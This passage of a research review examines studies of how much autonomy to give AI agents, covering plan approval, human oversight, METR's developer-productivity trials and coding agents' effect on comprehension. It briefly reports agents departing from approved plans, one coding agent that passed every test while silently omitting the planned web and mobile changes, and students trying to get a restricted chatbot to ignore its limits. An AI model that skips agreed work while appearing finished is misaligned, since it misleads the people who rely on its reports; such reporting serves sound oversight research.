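A second version of the simulated user had no solution plan but ran on o4-mini, a stronger model than the agent's. Success rose to 42.6%. Magentic-UI running alone on o4-mini scored 42.5% on the benchmark's separate test questions. The similar scores may be partly luck, since the questions differ, but they suggest that giving the agent the stronger model could have worked about as well as giving it to the simulated user.

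Real users can step in at any time, not only when the agent asks, so Mozannar and colleagues regard the simulated results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback. But real users rarely have a worked solution, and would hardly need the agent if they did. They may also be busy when the agent asks for help, whereas the simulated user was always available to reply. In the simulation, the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks, about once in each of those tasks.

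Twelve real people also tried Magentic-UI in hour-long sessions, running three tasks at once. They often edited the plan to add their own preferences, which the agent had no way of knowing. One participant noticed that the agent, while looking up prices for the Seattle aquarium, had wrongly assumed they lived outside Washington State. Participants in the errands experiment lacked this kind of knowledge, and user control is probably most useful when users have it. But another participant saw that the agent was not taking its aquarium prices from the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it". A third asked for six recipes, got five, and decided that was good enough.

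These sessions produced no success rate to compare with the 51.9%. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also tested Magentic-UI with real users, checking each result by hand and adjusting the criteria when a user changed the plan. This is a sensible way to measure success, because a fixed answer key would count a user's change of mind as an error.

### One policy with and without a clinician

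In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with human participants that kept the AI the same and changed only who controlled what. A robot pushed and turned a guidewire through a 3D-printed model of one patient's blood vessels, as a specialist does when treating a stroke. The researchers had trained the AI's steering policy only in simulation. Working alone on the physical model, the AI reached the target artery in 23% of runs.

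Thirteen participants, most of them specialists in such procedures, then shared control with the same policy. In several of the shared modes, 92–97% of runs succeeded. The best result came when the clinician could hand control to the AI and take it back at any time. Sharing control did not help when the AI pushed the wire and the clinician only turned it. Only 38% of those runs succeeded, probably because the AI could push the wire into a wrong branch before the clinician had finished turning it.

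The jump from 23% to 97% came from the participants making up for the AI's failures. The AI gave them no measurable help, since they reached the target in 95% of runs using the robot without AI and in every run by hand.

It is also weak evidence about office agents. The clinicians watched the wire on a live X-ray image, knew where it should go and could pull it back as soon as it went wrong. Nearly all of them could have done the job without help. A manager who gets back a merged customer list hasn't seen the agent drop sixty people from it, and someone who delegates a task because they don't know how to do it may not recognise a mistake. The evidence is limited even for catheters, because it covers one task in one plastic vessel model without blood flow.

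### Plan approval in spreadsheets

Office and coding products now often give users back control by letting them approve the agent's plan. Two studies from 2026 examined plan approval with much newer models than GPT-3.5-turbo. In both, people valued the extra control, but its effect on the finished work was much harder to detect.

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, built a plan mode for an Excel agent at Microsoft and compared the agent with and without it. Both versions ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Twenty-four spreadsheet users did one task with each version, such as drawing up a household budget or choosing a holiday from a large table of destinations. In plan mode, the agent asked clarifying questions and then showed a plan of at most seven short steps. It could not change the workbook until the user told it to start.

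The finished workbooks had similar contents with or without plan mode. Budgets made without a plan had more sheets and tables, but only slightly more distinct features. Of the 24 users, 22 were very satisfied with their plan-mode workbook and 23 with the other. Plan mode took 10.4 minutes on average, compared with 8.8 without it, even though it led to fewer rounds of changes afterwards. But when Kumar and colleagues asked users to compare the two modes directly, users favoured plan mode on nearly every question about creativity and collaboration, including how well they could steer the agent.

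Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan they saw, and only two used the editing controls that the researchers had built. Fourteen nevertheless praised the ability to edit or rearrange the steps. Kumar and colleagues call this "control without action" and consider it valuable in its own right. They seem right that it makes people more comfortable, and people may well stick with a tool that feels this way, but it does not improve the budget.

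The clarifying questions helped more than the plan. Users answered 88 of the 99 questions, and 44% of the requirements they expressed in plan mode came from those answers. Without plan mode, 41% of requirements came up only after users had seen the agent's changes to the workbook. Users expressed almost the same number of new requirements per task in the two conditions (6.5 and 6.4). With plan mode they told the agent the same sort of things earlier, which would explain why the workbooks came out alike. A budget is easy to correct late, but booked flights or a sent email would be harder to undo, so plan approval may be more useful for such tasks than it was in this experiment.

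The nine people who put the most requirements into their first requests enjoyed the agent more without plan mode. A round of questions mostly delays users who already know what they want and can write it down.

Another limitation is that the researchers judged the workbooks by counting features such as expense categories and charts, which cannot detect a wrong formula. If users in plan mode had caught more such errors, the comparison would not have shown it.

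### Reviewing a coding agent's plan

Researchers can check the result more reliably when the agent writes software, because they can run it. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) built a planning tool that makes a coding agent's plan easier to question. Waypoint has the agent list its assumptions with the evidence for each, explain its main decisions and the options it rejected, and state the checks the finished code must pass. The developer can comment on any part and send the plan back for revision.

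Sixteen developers each planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the built-in plan mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The study compares two kinds of plan approval, so it cannot measure the effect of adding plan approval for users who had none.

The developers felt more in control with Waypoint than without it (4.13 against 3.25 on a five-point scale) and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes (3.88 against 3.38). Fifteen of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. Their scores on a quiz about this did not differ significantly, but the quiz had only three questions, so it was a weak test of understanding. Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it.

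Felder and colleagues then had agents implement all 32 approved plans with no person involved, and implement the same features another 16 times without a plan. All 48 versions passed every test of the required behaviour. The models were strong enough to pass without a plan, so neither Waypoint nor planning itself could improve the results on this measure.

But the tests covered the database and the server, not what a user sees on the screen, so a version could pass them without completing the task. In one version that passed every test, the agent had stopped after the server work and left out the planned web and mobile changes.

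A better clue is whether the agent did what developers asked for during the review. One developer wanted deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with the days remaining shown. This wasn't in the original request, so an agent working alone could not have known it. The agents carried out 31 of 33 such requests from the Waypoint plans, but only 11 of 18 from the built-in plan modes. Most of the missed requests concerned promised tests and checks, not the feature itself.

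This is the best sign in either study that plan approval can improve the result by the user's own standard. Other parts of Waypoint probably contributed too, since it also has the agent work through its list of checks while coding and record the evidence. These steps made coding slower and more expensive, at 21.7 minutes and $4.15 per run, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29. The two sets of requests also differed, so the results of 31 of 33 and 11 of 18 are not directly comparable.

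The record of built-in plan modes also shows that an agent can depart from an approved plan, and a user who stops watching after approval will not see where it does. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 documented incidents with deployed agents and finds every type of failure at both of the autonomy levels it compares. Some of those failures would have got past an approval checkpoint. A collection of incidents cannot show how often this happens, but it is evidence against treating approval as sufficient protection.

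These results don't show whether the developers were right to feel readier, because every plan led to code that passed the tests, so letting the agent proceed was mostly safe. To find out whether Waypoint improves judgement, researchers would have to include some plans with serious flaws and see whether developers still approved them. A well-organised plan might make a false assumption easier to spot, but it might also look more trustworthy than it is, as the tidy plans in the errands experiment seem to have done.

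Much also depends on whether people read the plan. Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed 10 software practitioners about the plan modes they already used. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or approving them with little scrutiny, much as Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to inspect the code later. One of the five estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them half an hour when the software went live.

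## Experienced programmers with and without AI in METR's trials

A developer who says that reading a plan would have saved half an hour is guessing, and programmers can badly misjudge how AI affects their own time. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. The trial compared working with AI to working without it, and did not test different levels of autonomy.

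### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split longer ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They also forecast how long each task would take with and without AI.

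A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and an interactive agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could not use any generative AI.

Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin toss, they could not make AI look more productive by splitting the work into more pieces. They reported their active working time until the change was ready to go into the project, including any fixes a reviewer asked for. This comes close to total user time. Self-reported hours may be inaccurate, but where Becker and colleagues could check them against screen recordings, both gave about the same slowdown (24% and 25%).

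The researchers estimated the effect of AI with the equation

log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random variation. The percentage change in time is *e*<sup>β</sup> − 1. Including the forecast makes the estimate of AI's effect more precise, because forecasts predict completion times well. It also corrects for a small chance difference between the two groups: the average forecast was 116 minutes for the AI tasks and 106 for the others. The AI tasks took 34% longer before this correction and 19% longer after it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

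| | Change in time with AI | A task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 min |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 min |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 min |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 min |
| Measured | +19% | 71 min |

The interval nearly reaches zero, so the true slowdown may have been small. The evidence that the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is stronger, because even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving they believed AI gave them.

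Tasks that the developers expected to take longer usually did, with or without AI. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. But on nearly all tasks, they were too optimistic about how much it would help. A user deciding how much to leave to an agent relies on the same kind of impression, so feeling faster with an autonomous mode is weak evidence of being faster.

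Some developers said working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. They may have been mistaken about their speed, or they may have liked the easier work enough to accept some delay.

### Where the time went

The researchers labelled 84 hours of usable screen recordings by what developers were doing, to within about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for answers and reviewed the output, and they were idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting about 4%, or roughly six minutes and three minutes of a 71-minute task.

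Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. The rest still took time to request and read, and developers often tried again. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the code by hand. Most developers (56%) said they often had to make major changes even to the code they accepted.

One participant, who had maintained the same web-browser library for more than a decade, worked mostly with Cursor's agent. They expected to spend an hour writing a large batch of similar tests, but it took 4 hours and 20 minutes. The agent didn't follow the project's conventions despite examples in neighbouring folders, so the participant had to check each test and reword the instructions. Eventually it wrote three or four good tests in a row, then went wrong again, and the participant had to start a new session. On another task,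 a model produced lengthy arguments for adding a constant that isn't in the web standard.

Nobody knows how long those tests would have taken by hand, and some of this participant's tasks without AI overran too. But the account shows how an interactive agent can be slow even under supervision. The participant could correct every mistake, but had to make the same kinds of correction repeatedly. They also found using the agent more fun than writing repetitive code, because getting it to do the work was a bit like a game. That may be part of why it felt faster.

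Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. These included the AI's unreliability, the size and complexity of the projects, and the developers knowing the code so well that AI had little to add. Much of what the developers knew was also not written down, so the AI could not take it into account. For example, one developer mentioned a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual case in older data.

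The fifth cause was the developers' optimism about AI. They kept using it because they thought it was helping. They were free to stop whenever it slowed them down, so having the option should have done them little harm if they had judged its effect correctly.

The evidence for these causes is suggestive at best. For example, the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task a developer knew well, but 246 tasks are too few to divide into many groups. If familiarity matters, the result is weak evidence about how AI affects someone starting a small new project or working on unfamiliar code. Becker and colleagues say AI could speed up such work substantially.

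### How much the developers used agents

Developers used Cursor's agent in 55% of the tasks where they could use AI and its chat in 48%, with some tasks involving both. The agent could search and edit files, run commands and fix its own errors without constant input, and then showed its changes for the developer to accept or reject. It had much more autonomy than a chat window, but the developer was normally still at the keyboard.

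Becker and colleagues compare the slowdown by familiarity, experience with Cursor, and other factors, but not by whether developers used the agent. That comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because developers chose when to use the agent. If they used it for the most tedious jobs, those jobs might take longer for reasons unrelated to autonomy.

The 19% slowdown is also the effect of being allowed to use AI, whether or not developers used it. In the labelled recordings, developers used no AI in 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed. If being allowed to use it made no difference to those tasks, the slowdown on the others would be about 23%.

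In preliminary tests, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on tasks from several of the trial's projects. They often got the core of the change right but left out documentation and important tests, or broke the project's style rules, so a developer would have had to finish the job. The trial did not test whether developers who knew the code this well would have found that quicker or slower than guiding an agent through the task.

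### The 2026 follow-up

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, when many more programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. With AI, these ten took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

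METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do about half their tasks without it. The sample is therefore missing the people who expected the most from AI, which probably makes the estimated time saving too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to take part.

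Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. The coin toss still gives a fair comparison for the remaining tasks, but AI probably helps less with those than with the tasks left out. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves three-quarters of the time on two of them and nothing on the other eight. The overall saving is 15%, but if the developer leaves out those two tasks, the trial would show no saving.

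Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of theirs. If they gave up on the tasks that would have taken longest, the finished tasks make working without AI look faster than it was. This too would hide part of AI's benefit.

Running several agents at once can bias the result either way, because a developer who starts an agent and turns to something else cannot easily say how long the first task took. AI looks too slow if they count all the time the agent was running, and too fast if they forget the minutes they spent checking on it. The problem is worse with more autonomous agents, because much of the benefit lies in what the user gets done while the agent runs.

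Some developers said the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, differed with and without AI. Comparing times then favours whichever way of working produced the less thorough result. Others said they had switched to kinds of task that AI does well, so the time saved on those tasks may not reflect how much more valuable their work had become.

METR thinks the figures are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. Based partly on conversations with them, it believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much more. That seems right, because the first figure (19% slower) comes from 16 developers, the second (18% faster) comes from only ten of them, and the two intervals overlap slightly.

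*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, gives an idea of how much the missing tasks and developers could matter. The overall speedup in the data is about 6%. It rises to about 20% under assumptions about the missing data that deliberately lean towards a large benefit. The 20% figure is not the analyst's best guess, and the true speedup could be even higher if the missing developers are very different from the rest.

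The first trial probably had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls keeping tasks out of the study when they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% figure may therefore somewhat overstate the slowdown, even for early 2025. The participant found it plausible that AI had slowed them down at the time, but found a slowdown much harder to believe with the models released a few months later.

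### Time savings in transcripts

METR also tried to estimate time savings without asking anyone to give up AI. Deng (2026), in METR's *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*, used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff members in January 2026. For each person and day, Deng calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time with AI

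Deng measured the time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several agents. For the time without AI, GPT-5 estimated from a shortened version of each transcript how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the parts that had succeeded. Failed requests counted as zero.

The factor ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people. Deng calls it a soft upper bound on how much more productive they were, because most of the known errors make it too high.

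One of these errors is in GPT-5's estimates. Deng compared them with 34 estimates by staff members and found that they were usually too high, though typically within a factor of two or three. Several people also estimated how much faster they had been with Claude Code over a few days' work, and every answer was below Deng's central estimate for that person. Developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated how much AI helped them, so there is some reason to doubt a method that gives even higher estimates than users do.

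The count of time with AI may also leave out some of the work of checking the AI's code. Someone who reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing a message may add nothing to the count, while a message that takes ten seconds to write counts as ten minutes.

*Task substitution* is harder to correct for. People do some work only because AI has made it easy, such as building a small, nonessential tool. In Deng's validation sample, one staff member would not have done 3.5 of eight tasks without AI (one task counted as half). Those tasks made up about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand.

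Suppose that person spends two hours with an agent on work that would take ten hours by hand, a time savings factor of 5. If 47% of the work is extra, AI has replaced only 5.3 hours of work that they would otherwise have done, and the factor falls to about 2.7. The extra work is probably worth something, so the real gain lies between the two. The value of that work depends on whether anyone uses the new tool, which the transcript doesn't show. METR (2026) later surveyed technical workers and asked about gains in speed and value separately.

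The factor also covers only the part of the day that people spend with Claude Code. Deng gives the example of a researcher who codes four times faster for four hours and then sits in meetings for another four. In those eight hours, they do what would otherwise take 20 hours, so they work 2.5 times faster over the whole day.

The person with the highest factor also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 main agents when active, while the other six averaged between about 1.1 and 1.5. This is some evidence that more autonomy can save time, since a user can run several agents only by leaving each alone for a while. But this evidence comes from one person, who may also have had more work that was easy to split up. Deng thinks running agents in parallel may well raise the factor substantially, but warns that the additional tasks may be less valuable. The 2025 trial had developers complete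 tasks one at a time, so it could have missed this kind of benefit.

### A later trial with AI in both groups

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot METR reported in November 2026, avoids several of these problems. METR gave everyone the same task, making a script for training an AI model run faster, and allowed eight hours of active work. It randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Because the task was fixed, participants also couldn't hold back the tasks where AI would help most.

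People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This measures the benefit of a better model to someone who already has a good one, but not how much faster either group was than people without AI. The single optimisation task also may not resemble the maintenance work in the earlier trials. Because the model changed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy, but the same design could do so with one model and randomly assigned levels of autonomy.

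## Coding assistants and coding agents compared in controlled studies

METR's first trial, which found a 19% slowdown, does little to help people who already use AI decide how much work to leave to it. The best experimental evidence for leaving more to AI comes from Chen and colleagues, who had 20 students use GitHub Copilot and the agent OpenHands on the same kinds of programming task. The students reached a correct solution 25% of the time with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands. A 2026 experiment with 54 students also found that an agent helped people finish more of a task, but those people knew their own code much less well afterwards.

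### Copilot and OpenHands on the same kinds of task

Chen and colleagues ran their experiment in April and May 2025. Each student had 40 minutes with each tool, in random order. Some had to gather data from the web and analyse it, for example by listing at least 50 home sales in a Hawaiian town and working out the best time to sell. Others had to add a feature to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library, or fix a bug in another large library.

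With 20 students, the success rates correspond to five correct solutions with Copilot and twelve with OpenHands. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.02), though its exact size is uncertain. The researchers chose web and bug-fixing tasks that OpenHands had failed to solve alone in an earlier evaluation. The students' instructions and corrections therefore probably contributed to the 60% success rate, so it is evidence for using an agent with a person guiding it rather than for full delegation.

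The earlier averages for students' own effort, 12.5 minutes with OpenHands and 25.1 with Copilot, leave out everyone who failed, so they probably understate the agent's advantage. If every failed attempt had taken the student the full 40 minutes, students would have spent 39 minutes per correct solution with OpenHands and 145 with Copilot.

However, Chen and colleagues measured effort differently for the two tools. They counted all the time from start to finish with Copilot, but only the time between the agent stopping and the student's next message restarting it with OpenHands. This left out any time students spent reading code while the agent worked, or checking the final version without sending another message. Some of the 12.6 minutes saved may therefore be checking time that the method missed.

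### Where students saved effort

The agent saved students little effort on writing code compared with the assistant, because AI wrote most of the first version with either tool. They typically pasted the task description into the chat and waited for an answer.

OpenHands saved students work in setting up and testing code. With Copilot, students had to install the right version of Python and the packages the project needed, which took one of them about eight minutes. OpenHands usually did this without being asked. Copilot users also had to run the code themselves and copy any errors back into the chat, whereas OpenHands could run its own code, read the errors and try again. Students then mostly asked OpenHands to show or explain its changes and told it what still didn't work.

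Installing packages suits an autonomous agent because it involves few decisions that depend on the user's preferences, and a failed installation is usually obvious. The savings were smallest on bug fixes, perhaps because finding the right change in a large library takes more judgement.

Students agreed that OpenHands let them do new things (4.25 on a five-point scale) and that it took less mental effort (3.95). They were divided on whether it was faster or more satisfying. Although they solved more than twice as many tasks with it, they leaned towards using Copilot in future.

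One reason may be that the students found the agent's work harder to follow. A narrow majority (55%) said they understood Copilot's output better, but the overall preference on this question could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and nobody tested what the students actually understood. Their comments do support this explanation. One student asked OpenHands whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and another had not expected it to create ten files with more than a thousand lines each. A third found Copilot's mistakes useful: "it's the bad code and errors that helps me understand the changes".

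### What else differed between the two tools

Nobody solved either web data task with Copilot. If the researchers divided the students evenly among the three types of task, six or seven worked on the web tasks, so these could account for much of the seven-student gap. A step-by-step assistant with the same web browser as OpenHands might have narrowed it.

The difference in models probably mattered less, since Copilot users could also choose the model OpenHands ran on, and Chen and colleagues considered the available models similarly capable. But Copilot's chat panel had its own agent mode, so some students may have given Copilot more autonomy than the comparison assumes. That would make the measured difference between Copilot and OpenHands too small.

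Three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. They had an interest in the agent doing well, although they also published the students' complaints and reluctance to switch. But the students' inexperience with agents probably worked against OpenHands. Forty minutes is also too short to show whether someone can maintain the code a month later.

A newer experiment, *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026), avoids differences between products by comparing two modes of Copilot. Twenty-four developers familiarized themselves with an existing codebase using either Ask mode or Agent mode. Agent mode cut the average completion time by 61.7% and the developers' rating of their workload by 57.4%, but the code was not significantly more correct.

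Even in this comparison, the assistant and the agent differ in more than autonomy. Ask mode is meant for explanations and short code examples, while Agent mode can work with the project's files (Microsoft, 2025). For someone new to a codebase, that access could save a lot of time even if the agent had to ask before every edit. Still, two experiments with different agents found large savings in users' effort, so the benefit is probably real for tasks of this kind. Appelt and Glauben also saw developers move from active collaboration to passive supervision, and worried that this could lead to over-reliance and a loss of skill.

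### Building a game with an agent or a restricted chatbot

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested what people understood after working this way. Valerie Chen, who led the Copilot and OpenHands study, also worked on this one. The 54 participants, all computer science students, had up to 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. In the game, two players take turns placing two symbols each on a five-by-five board, and whoever fills a whole row or column wins. The students wrote HTML for the content, CSS for the appearance and JavaScript for the game's logic.

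The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two tools, both running on GPT-4.1. One was an interactive agent built on the open-source program Aider, which edited the student's files directly, summarised its changes and let the student accept or reject them. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code. It gave only generic snippets of a few lines and refused to write parts of the game or debug it. After the chatbot told one student how to do something for a single square, the student complained about having to repeat it 25 times. Five students tried to get the chatbot to ignore its restrictions.

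The experiment compares using an agent with writing most of the code yourself, whereas an ordinary chatbot would have written whole functions for the student to paste in. The results therefore probably overstate what someone would lose by switching from a chatbot to an agent.

As in the earlier experiment, the agent helped people finish. Its users submitted their games in less time, and those games followed more of the 15 rules used to measure accuracy. They also needed about half as many prompts, averaging 5.8 compared with 11.6 for chatbot users. Chatbot users who had done better on a web programming quiz also built better games, but prior knowledge made little difference among agent users because nearly all of their games scored highly.

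### What the students knew about their own code

After submitting the game, each student answered up to 12 questions about their own code, which a language model wrote from the student's files. Students could no longer see their code, except for the snippets in the questions. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names occur in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
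| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

The four averages come to about 67% for agent users and 84% for chatbot users. The widest gap was in recognising one's own code, where agent users did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

That question makes the practical problem look worse than it is, because both snippets did the same thing. Someone who forgets which of two ways they used to centre a page can still maintain it. Without this question, the averages are about 69% and 80%, a gap of 11 percentage points instead of 17. Agent users also did worse at explaining what a piece of their code was for, which is more worrying because they would need to know that to repair it.

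The two groups did equally well at predicting what a change would do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that agent users may have understood how the page behaved without understanding the code behind it, or that the questions may have been too easy. The first explanation seems more likely, since agent users had watched the game run and each group got a quarter of its answers wrong.

Among students with equally accurate games, agent users scored lower on comprehension than chatbot users. The researchers also found the two groups' questions similar in difficulty, although chatbot users' shorter and often incomplete programs might have led to easier ones. Chatbot users' JavaScript files averaged 83 lines, compared with 125 for agent users, and the researchers did not ask about features a student had not attempted.

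Students had no particular reason to study the code. Nobody had told them that questions would follow, and only 16% expected to have to change the game later. People who know they will maintain a program might read the agent's edits more closely.

### Extending the game without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to extend the game they had submitted earlier by adding a new way to win, colours for the two players' symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot, so the former agent users had to write the code themselves. The researchers scored the result on 12 rules.

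Agent users did slightly better on average. To see why, Balepur and colleagues began with a regression, an equation that estimates how much each factor contributes to a score:

*extension score* = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> · *tool* + β<sub>2</sub> · *background* + β<sub>3</sub> · (*tool* × *background*)

Here *tool* is 0 for the agent and 1 for the chatbot, and *background* is the result of the earlier quiz. The last term lets the effect of prior knowledge differ between the two tools. The equation explained only about 5% of the variation in scores, adjusted for the number of factors.

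The researchers then added the accuracy of the first game, which raised the figure to 22%. With accuracy included, chatbot users did better than agent users whose first games were equally good. Adding comprehension raised the figure to 34%. Students with a better first game did better at extending it, and so did students who understood their code.

A second model put these steps together and estimated how much of the agent's effect came by each route.

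| How the agent affected the extension | Percentage points | Rules out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Through a more accurate first game | +17.7 | +2.1 |
| Through lower comprehension | −20.4 | −2.4 |
| In other ways | +6.5 | +0.8 |
| **Total** | **+3.8** | **+0.5** |

The agent gave students a better first game but left them less able to build on it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Under the same model, agent users would have been about 1.7 rules behind chatbot users if the agent had not improved the first game.

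This explanation is plausible, but random assignment supports only part of it. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, so the overall difference between them is a fair estimate of the agent's effect. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether the agent helped or hurt, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points worse to 24 points better.

Comparing students with equally good games loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because the tool itself affected how good the games were. Suppose nine in ten students complete a game with the agent, but only four in ten do with the chatbot. Among students with complete games, the agent group then includes nearly everyone, while the chatbot group includes only those who could manage with very little help. Those chatbot users would probably extend their games better even if using an agent didn't harm anyone's understanding.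 The background quiz only partly corrects for this, since its 12 multiple-choice questions are a rough measure of skill and don't measure patience.

The experimenters did not decide who would understand the code either, and students who did may also have been better programmers in ways that the quiz missed. The scoring also strengthens the link between the two games. Six of the 12 rules counted as broken if the extended game still could not place symbols or detect a win, so students with an incomplete first game had to repair it before they could earn those points.

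The total is the relevant figure for most users, because someone who gets a better first version from an agent keeps that advantage when they extend it. The adjusted comparison matters more to people who would have written an equally good first version themselves, since they gain little accuracy from the agent and still end up understanding the code less. Many experienced programmers may be in this group, but the experiment studied students, so it provides little evidence about them.

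### Pasted prompts and unread edits

About 79% of the prompts to the agent copied the task's requirements, and 25 of the 27 agent users did this at least once. The nine who also translated requirements into technical terms, for example by naming the page element that should show the score, averaged 74% on the comprehension questions, compared with 65% for those who copied. These groups overlap, and the 65% is close to the average for all agent users because nearly everyone copied, so the share of copied prompts is more informative. Among students with similar quiz results, those who copied more and used fewer technical prompts tended to understand less.

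The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 63.5% on understanding, slightly below the copiers. They may have asked because they were already confused.

Comprehension also varied with how students reviewed the agent's edits. Six students sometimes sent their next prompt without responding to the edits, which automatically accepted them. These students averaged 61.5% on comprehension, while the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 77.7%. But the file-by-file reviewers had also scored 11 points higher on the background quiz. Automatic acceptance was still associated with lower comprehension after the researchers adjusted for that difference, but with so few students this is only weak evidence. The file-by-file reviewers also scored below the chatbot users, who averaged 84%, so reading an agent's code may not teach people as much about it as writing their own.

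Experiments on learning give some evidence that these habits matter. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, describes one in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz, and the losses were associated with delegating the work. Across other trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate results but hurt later performance without it, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Participants in all these trials chose how to use the AI, so weaker or less interested learners may have been the ones who delegated.

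AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test than those who could not, and a smaller advantage remained after a week. Unlike Balepur and colleagues' students, who were trying to finish a game, these students were trying to learn the material.

### Why students preferred the agent anyway

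The agent users recognised that they understood their code less well. Across both groups, students who said they understood their code generally scored higher. The students judged their own understanding more accurately than the programmers in METR's first trial judged their own speed.

The students still preferred the agent. Even those who had worked only with the chatbot rated an agent 3.9 out of 5 for future tasks and the chatbot 2.7. The option of switching between the two scored slightly higher, at 4.1. One agent user rarely reviewed the code despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". Another student asked what the point of learning it all was "when the AI can build it out for you".

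The students built the game for extra course credit, and nobody would play it again. With the agent, they got a better game with less work, and their weaker understanding of the code mattered only if someone asked about it. Their preference for the agent shows that it suited this task, but it is weak evidence about software they would have to maintain for years.

### When a finished task is enough

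Whether task success includes understanding the code depends on what the user needs to do next. Someone who wants a chart for tomorrow's meeting can check it against the data and then forget the code. But someone who will run a shop's website has to update it when prices or delivery rules change, and may have to find out why an order went missing.

Suppose an agent saves the user 12.6 minutes, as OpenHands did for successful students, but weaker understanding adds a hypothetical 30 minutes to each later repair. The user then loses time overall if they expect more than about 0.4 repairs per program. The agent is clearly worth using for a chart they will use once, but for a website that needs a change every month, the extra repair time would soon exceed the time saved.

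*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found, in an experiment with at most 35 participants, that AI tools sped up coding but slowed down later work that required understanding the code, such as finding bugs. The sample was small, but users are likely to face this kind of work when a program breaks.

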